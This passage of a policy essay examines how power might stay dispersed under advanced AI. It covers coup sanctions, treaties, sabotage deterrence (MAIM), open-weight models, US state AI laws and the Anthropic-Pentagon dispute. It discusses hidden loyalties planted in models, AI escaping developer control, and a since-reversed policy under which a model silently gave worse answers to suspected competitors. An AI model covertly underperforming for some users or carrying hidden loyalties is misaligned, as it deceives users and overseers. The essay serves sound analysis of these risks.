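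Powell, Lasley and Schiel (2016), in *Combating Coups d'état in Africa, 1950–2014*, used statistical models covering 65 years and found a fall in coup activity larger than the effect of the end of the Cold War. They credit the fall to the African Union, which seemed to deter coups even in countries where it should have had little leverage. Wobig compared countries with and without democracy clauses between 1991 and 2008. Those with clauses had fewer coup attempts, and the attempts were less likely to succeed, but Wobig found that the evidence varied widely from case to case.

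None of these studies can fully separate the effect of the rules from other influences on coups. The African Union began on a single date for almost the whole continent, so anything else that changed at about the same time could explain part of the fall in coups. Countries that adopt democracy clauses may also be the ones where coups were already becoming less likely.

The later record is much less encouraging. Schiel and Powell noted in *Silent Guns* (September 2017) that Africa had gone two years without even an attempted coup. Within six years, soldiers had taken power in Mali, Guinea, Sudan, Burkina Faso, Niger and Gabon. The penalties may once have worked and then lost their effect as enforcement became less predictable and coup leaders found other foreign backers, including Russia. The African Union didn't suspend Chad in 2021, when generals installed the late president's son. *Patterns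 of African Union Sanctions on Coups d’État* (2025) argues that member states' political interests help to explain when the union imposes and lifts sanctions.

Penalties therefore seem to deter some coups when the country depends on outsiders and those outsiders act together. Neither condition would hold for a power grab in the United States or China. Their governments don't depend on foreign aid, and a ruler with a large AI workforce would need even less from abroad.

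### Can human-rights treaties restrain a ruler?

Wobig is pessimistic about what this means for human-rights law. Leaders benefit personally from rules against coups, and if they enforce even those with mixed success, they are unlikely to try harder to enforce human-rights treaties, which restrict their own conduct.

The legal scholar Oona Hathaway's *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002) examined genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's political representation, using data on 166 countries over nearly 40 years. Countries that had ratified treaties generally had better records than those that hadn't. After Hathaway allowed for other differences between countries, however, ratification was often associated with no improvement, and sometimes with worse ratings than expected. She suggested that governments get credit for joining a treaty while nobody checks closely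 whether they comply, so joining can relieve the pressure for real change.

The political scientist Beth Simmons argued in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009) that treaties work mainly through people inside a country, by putting an issue on the political agenda, giving lawyers something to cite in court, and giving citizens a cause to organise around. Stable democracies need this help less, and people in stable dictatorships can't make much use of it. Simmons found the strongest effects in countries between the two, where citizens had both a reason to organise and some chance of success.

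Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers measure abuse. Christopher Fariss argued in 2014 that monitors such as Amnesty International had become stricter over the decades, looking in more places and classing more acts as abuse. A country could therefore improve while its rating stayed the same. When Fariss corrected for this, countries that had ratified the UN Convention against Torture had better records. That weakens Hathaway's most troubling result, though it doesn't show how much of the improvement the convention caused.

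Treaties may also help dictators. In 2011 James Hollyer and Peter Rosendorff argued that some sign the torture convention because they intend to break it. By accepting a legal duty and openly ignoring it, they show opponents how far they will go to stay in power. Authoritarian governments that signed stayed in office longer and faced less opposition, which fits this argument. But secure rulers might have been more willing to sign, which weakens the evidence that signing kept them in power.

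If Simmons is right, an AI agreement could help in the early stages of a power grab, while judges are still independent and strikes can still put pressure on the government. It would help much less once the ruler had replaced officials and soldiers with loyal AI. The two leading AI powers have also limited the effect of human-rights law within their borders. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights guarantees genuine elections, but China has signed it without ratifying it. The United States ratified it in 1992 but declared that people can't enforce its main provisions directly in American courts.

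### What could an AI agreement add?

An agreement could require each government to share its most capable models. Plan A would give the public access to permitted models, and Forethought recommends that developers share capabilities with several independent parties so that no small group has exclusive access. A treaty could go further and require the executive to give the legislature, the courts and opposition parties models as good as its own. Forethought addresses its advice to developers and national governments, so applying it to a treaty is an inference. Sharing only with foreign governments would do less, since they might have no interest in helping the ruler's opponents at home. Powerful states would object that wider access makes theft easier and lets adversaries study the weaknesses of military systems. A head of government might also refuse in order to keep an advantage over domestic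 opponents.

Foreign inspectors could make a secret project harder to hide. Scher and Thiergart describe verification methods for checking a rival's compliance, but the same methods might reveal that a president's office was using far more compute than it had declared, or a different model from the one the legislature had approved. The effect would depend on who received the findings, and MIRI's draft guarantees full access only to the American and Chinese governments. A foreign government might keep quiet about a plot to blackmail the plotter or to gain a friendly ruler. It would be safer to send the findings to the inspected country's own legislature and courts as well. This is also an inference, based on Simmons's finding that treaties work through people at home. The United States and China would resist because of the risk of spying, and the American misuse of UNSCOM gives other countries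 reason to take that risk seriously.

Rules on military AI would address the danger most directly. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and let no one person direct enough of it to stage a coup. Two rival states could agree to follow these rules, though it isn't obvious why either would care whether the other complied. One possible reason is fear of what an unchecked ruler in the rival country might do with its weapons.

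A partial precedent dates from 1994, when the states that now belong to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, including the United States and Russia, pledged to keep their armed forces and internal security services under democratic control. The pledge isn't legally binding, and it hasn't stopped the Russian president from using those forces against domestic opponents. A binding version for AI would need inspectors to examine command software, which armies guard closely. Commanders would also worry that limits on who can give orders would slow them down in a war.

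An AI agreement could also have its own democracy clause, under which a government that cancelled an election would lose access to chips and advanced models. This is an inference from the evidence on aid. The clause might work against countries that rent AI from abroad, as most autocracies do, provided that American and Chinese suppliers both cut them off. If only one did, these countries could turn to the other, much as coup leaders turned to rival patrons during the Cold War. The clause would also give the supplier countries great influence over which governments survived, while their own leaders would face no comparable threat.

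China would not sign a clause that required competitive elections. It might accept a narrower clause banning hidden loyalties in government and military AI, because party leaders, like an American president, have good reason to fear an official or executive who secretly controls the systems they rely on. Like the anti-coup rules, such a ban would appeal to rulers because it protects them from their subordinates. It would be much harder to persuade rulers to accept rules that protect the public from them.

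## Can power be kept dispersed without a treaty?

Power might stay dispersed without a treaty, though the debate often treats a treaty and a takeover as the only possible outcomes. Rival states might sabotage any bid for dominance, many people might have capable AI of their own, mid-sized countries might build a third frontier project, or courts and legislatures might restrain companies and presidents at home. Governments could start on any of these without waiting for the United States and China to agree.

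### Threatening to sabotage a rival

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, argues that no great power would let a rival build a superintelligence that could overpower it. The threatened state would disable the project first. It might start by secretly sabotaging a training run, then launch open cyberattacks, and bomb the data centre if nothing else worked. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). If every state expects such an attack, that should deter them all from trying to win outright, and several powers would remain.

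Nuclear deterrence threatens revenge after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens to stop a project before it succeeds. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out that this can deter a state even if it would never learn who sabotaged its project. They consider frontier AI an easy target currently, because its big, hot data centres are hard to hide underground, most developers have lax security, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile.

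States have sabotaged their enemies' nuclear programmes before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists Allied operations against Nazi Germany's, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. These cases support MAIM only modestly. Germany was already at war with the saboteurs, North Korea built a bomb anyway, and none of the three could retaliate with an equal attack on its enemy's programme, as the United States and China could.

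A threat also deters only if ignoring it is worse than giving in. Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, who argue that a state that halts its own project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys. Suppose that winning is worth *W* and stopping is worth nothing. A rival disables the project with probability *s*, which costs the state an extra *L* in wrecked equipment and conflict. Racing is then worthwhile if

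(1 − *s*)*W* > *sL*,

so the threat deters only if *s* is greater than *W*/(*W* + *L*). If *L* is a quarter of *W*, sabotage has to be more than 80% likely to succeed. If *L* is zero, even near-certain sabotage is not enough. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still help, because a determined state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project and might avoid the methods that alarm its rivals most.

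The saboteur also has to know when to act. According to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), counting chips and data centres can mislead. A government might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and mistake this for a bid for dominance. It might also miss a better algorithm, as American officials seem to have done before DeepSeek released its cheap R1 model in January 2025. Each side would know that the other might strike by mistake, which gives both a reason to strike first.

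False alarms can outnumber real ones even if intelligence is good. Suppose there is a 5% chance in any year that a rival is making a real bid for dominance. Spies notice 90% of real bids, and raise a false alarm in 10% of the years without one. The chance that an alarm is real is then

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1),

or about 32%. If inspections cut false alarms to 1%, it rises to 83%.

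Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information is dangerous but blame the race to superintelligence, which would create the same fears without MAIM. They want rivals to agree in advance on what would provoke sabotage. Their clearest red line is the point at which AI systems do all the research that produces their successors. They expect superintelligence to arrive months or years after that, leaving time to respond. But companies are approaching that line gradually, since AI already does a growing share of their research, and a foreign spy agency would struggle to tell when human researchers had stopped contributing.

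Better defences could make MAIM more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, deterrence would depend on missiles alone. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore want states to avoid hardening their projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. Others at RAND recommend almost the opposite. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) calls for the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, so that it could survive falling behind for a while. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) adds mutual restraint and assurances. Resilience seems safer than a threat of preventive war, but it works only if a defender can hold out against a superintelligence long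 enough to catch up.

MAIM doesn't fully replace an agreement either. Hendrycks and Khoja write that minimal forms need no new treaty but that "more stable forms include verification and enforcement". It also protects states rather than citizens. If a president used existing AI to cancel an election, that wouldn't threaten any other state's survival, so no other state would have a reason to sabotage the data centres involved.

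### Giving many people capable AI

Nobody can take back an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. When the US government barred foreigners from Anthropic's two best models in June 2026, a newspaper or a small country running its own copy of another model could have kept working. Exclusive control of good AI makes a power grab easier. Wide access weakens that control by letting opponents use AI to check a government's claims, find flaws in its systems and organise. The best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones on public tests.

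Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, argued in July 2026 that safety has become a reason to let a handful of companies decide who may work on frontier AI. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he cites an Anthropic policy under which its model could silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers objected, but Konwinski thought the deeper problem was the company's assumption that it had the right to make that decision.

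Konwinski compares AI to the internet, whose designers chose open protocols that no company owned, though telecommunications companies had strong incentives to build something closed. The comparison has limits, because a protocol costs almost nothing to copy, while he puts the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions of dollars. He proposes a research commons, funded with public and philanthropic money, where academics could work near the frontier without joining a private laboratory, but he does not want openness regardless of the consequences. He concedes that even a well-funded commons would not match the largest companies' budgets.

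Wide access to equal models would prevent a monopoly on capable AI, but it wouldn't give people equal power, because the organisation with the most chips can run the most copies. If one copy needs 64 chips, roughly what Mozilla listed for serving the Kimi K3 model, a university with 64 can run one and a government with 100,000 can run about 1,560. The number of copies may matter as much as their quality for reading intercepted messages or searching software for weaknesses.

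Open models also help would-be rulers. An autocracy that downloads a model doesn't depend on foreign suppliers that could cut it off, and anyone who downloads one can retrain it so that it won't refuse to spy on dissidents or help with a coup.

The usual objection to dispersing AI is that criminals and terrorists could misuse it. Dean Ball fears concentrated power too, but he rejects the most radical decentralisation because he thinks power is also badly balanced if any malicious person can easily harm millions. He thinks a small category of serious risks requires collective action, which governments should keep as narrow as possible. Plan A's ban on new open-weight models is much broader, since it would also cover harmless uses.

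In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin proposes to reduce the damage that misuse can do by speeding up work on technologies that favour defence over attack, such as indoor air cleaning, rapid vaccines, more secure software, and tools that help people judge what is true. These defences protect everyone without requiring an authority to decide who is trustworthy. A country that could stop an engineered virus from spreading would have less need to monitor every biologist or restrict every model.

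This is the most attractive argument for wide access, because it deals with the reason people give for centralising AI. Its weakness is that people could copy a dangerous model around the world in a day, while replacing the ventilation in schools and offices would take years. Even Buterin, a leading advocate of decentralisation, has since proposed an international backstop in case defences aren't ready. In 2025 he suggested that governments develop a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two in an emergency. Industrial AI chips would need regular approval from three international bodies, which could authorise all of them or none, so that nobody could exempt a favoured user.

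### A third centre of power

Abecassis and colleagues argue that mid-sized countries must choose between dependency and weakness. If they rely on American or Chinese AI, the supplier can raise prices, read their data or cut them off. If they avoid it, their economies and armies fall behind. Open-weight models don't fully solve this, because the American and Chinese governments will probably block the release of models they consider militarily sensitive.

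They propose sharing the fixed cost of training through a joint project. The project would have a few large sites, a leadership free to make quick decisions, and oversight by member governments. Its members would also find it harder than a single country would to keep the models from everyone else, because their interests would differ.

The EU has committed over €20 billion to AI computing and plans five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 specialised chips each by 2027. These would be a serious resource but a small share of the world's computing power. If each chip were equal to an H100, 500,000 of them would be about 3% of the world's stock in January 2026, though newer chips would count for more. American companies expected to spend more than $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 alone.

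Abecassis and colleagues think the project would not have to match that spending. They cite DeepSeek and the French company Mistral, which came close to the frontier for less money through clever design. They also found that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That measure is generous, since it would include a Canadian who has spent a whole career in California and may not want to leave.

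The main weakness is that the chips would come mostly from American companies. The US government could let the project grow while it looked harmless, then restrict chip sales once it became a rival. Members that control parts of the chip supply chain could retaliate, but only if they were willing to risk their alliance with the United States.

If the project succeeded, it would make world domination harder, because another group of states would have the expertise to find hidden loyalties in foreign systems and the AI to resist an attack. It would do less to protect citizens of member states from their own governments, which would also gain access to better AI. It might also speed up the race by giving the United States and China another competitor.

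### What the American state laws require

Three American states now have laws on frontier AI. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) describes the New York and California laws, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, covers the audits in Illinois.

| Law | In force | Main duties of large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers |
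| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours; fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

None of these laws treats a seizure of power as a risk in its own right. SB 53 covers single incidents in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The incidents it lists involve help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes that an AI system commits without meaningful human oversight, and AI that escapes its developer's control. An AI system that hacked a ministry on its own initiative might fall into the second category, but it would not if the developer's chief executive supervised the hack. The law also excludes risks from lawful activity by the federal government.

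Some of its provisions could still hinder someone plotting to seize power. Developers must explain how they protect unreleased models from unauthorised changes, including by insiders, and how they manage catastrophic risks from using models internally. A rogue engineer who tried to plant a hidden loyalty in a model would have to get past those protections, but a chief executive could authorise the change. Staff who assess safety risks can report catastrophic risks and breaches of the law without losing their jobs, but this protection doesn't cover every abuse of power.

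Illinois's audits look the most promising, because an outsider will regularly examine the company. A legislature could require auditors to test models for hidden loyalties and check who has access to them before release, and could make developers record what executives ask the models to do. Forethought recommends similar measures against coups. Congress could still override state laws, and it considered doing so in 2025, when Anthropic lobbied against a ban on state AI regulation, according to Semafor's *Hours after Pentagon bans Anthropic, OpenAI strikes defense deal*.

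### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

These laws restrain companies. A dispute in 2026 tested whether a company and the courts could restrain the federal government.

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The contract allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use a law meant for essential industries to force it to provide its services. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary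 Judgment* (2026) sets out these events.

The word "lawful" mattered because American law permits a great deal of surveillance. According to New York Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic-Pentagon breakdown*, talks broke down because the Pentagon wanted to analyse commercial data on Americans in bulk, including their locations and browsing histories. Government agencies can buy much of this data without a warrant. AI can combine the records of millions of people, which makes the data far more revealing.

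On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company. Hours later OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. Altman said that OpenAI also prohibited domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that the Pentagon had accepted this in the agreement. However, OpenAI had already allowed "all lawful uses" on another military platform. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reports that by June the Pentagon was also testing models from Google and xAI.

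Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. It had kept negotiating with Anthropic after the ban, which made little sense if it feared sabotage. But Lin noted that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

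On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law in the California case covers an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system, while the law in the Washington case covers "any person" who might "manipulate" one. The majority held that manipulation required no hostile motive. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was enough to qualify. The judges also disagreed with Lin about the government's motive, finding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic because of the contract dispute, not its opinions.

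Judge Karen Henderson dissented. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that she thought Congress had been worried about threats such as foreign sabotage, not an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products. Under the majority's reading, a contractor that refused a minister's terms could be labelled a security threat. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government urged the court to refuse on 18 November.

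The courts limited what the government could do to Anthropic. If Lin's ruling stands, a president can't use that law to cut a critic off from every defence contractor. Anthropic also survived the ban comfortably, and the appeals court noted that the company's reported valuation had since risen above $900 billion. But a small company that depended on military contracts might have given in before a judge heard the case.

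But neither ruling requires the government to respect a supplier's refusal. Even if Anthropic won completely, the Pentagon could still buy from someone else, so a company can block a use of AI only if every capable competitor also refuses. Competition protects the public from one company's abuse of power, but it also makes it easier for a government to get around one company's ethical objections. OpenAI and Google employees showed some solidarity by filing a brief in their personal capacities in support of Anthropic, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

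The September ruling is a problem for anyone who hopes that AI will refuse to take part in a coup. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system using Claude might "fail to engage" when needed. A commander would face the same uncertainty with a model trained to refuse illegal orders, and the government could now exclude the model's maker on similar grounds.

The government's supporters also have a point about accountability. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a supplier able to withhold its technology is a risk whatever its intentions. A chief executive who could switch off part of an army would hold alarming power too. Congress could keep the final say from both Anthropic and the Pentagon by deciding which orders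 military AI must refuse and applying that rule to every supplier.

### How each would fare in a race

An unrestrained race would probably weaken deterrence most. Secrecy would mean each side knew less about the other's projects, and better defences would leave fewer ways to intervene short of bombing. Plan A combines deterrence with an agreement that provides for inspectors. The inspectors would reduce false alarms, and the threat of sabotage would give both sides a reason to let them in.

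Competition currently encourages companies to release open-weight models, since those that are behind can win users by giving their models away. That may not last, because a government would probably block the release of a model it believed could help win a war, and a company with a large lead would have little reason to release its models. An agreement could help keep power dispersed by capping how capable AI may become while allowing anyone to use models below the cap. It could also concentrate power, since several of the proposed treaties would restrict open models. Defensive technology is useful with or without an agreement, but a slower race would give people more time to install it.

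The middle-power project has a similar problem. In a race, the leaders would want the best chips for themselves, and the frontier might move too fast for a new organisation to catch up. A cap on the leaders would let the project narrow the gap if the cap left it room to build. MIRI's draft would not leave that room, because it would forbid anyone from doing new frontier training.

Domestic checks depend least on foreign governments, but foreign rivalry can still weaken them. In April the appeals court declined to suspend the Pentagon's ban on Anthropic while the case continued, partly because it was reluctant to manage military purchasing "during an active military conflict". If a race looked like a national emergency, judges and legislators would have more reasons to defer to the president. An agreement would make that deference harder to justify, though courts would then have to watch how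 the executive used its new licensing powers. Illinois's audits will begin in 2028 with or without a treaty, and before then legislators could widen them to cover hidden loyalties.
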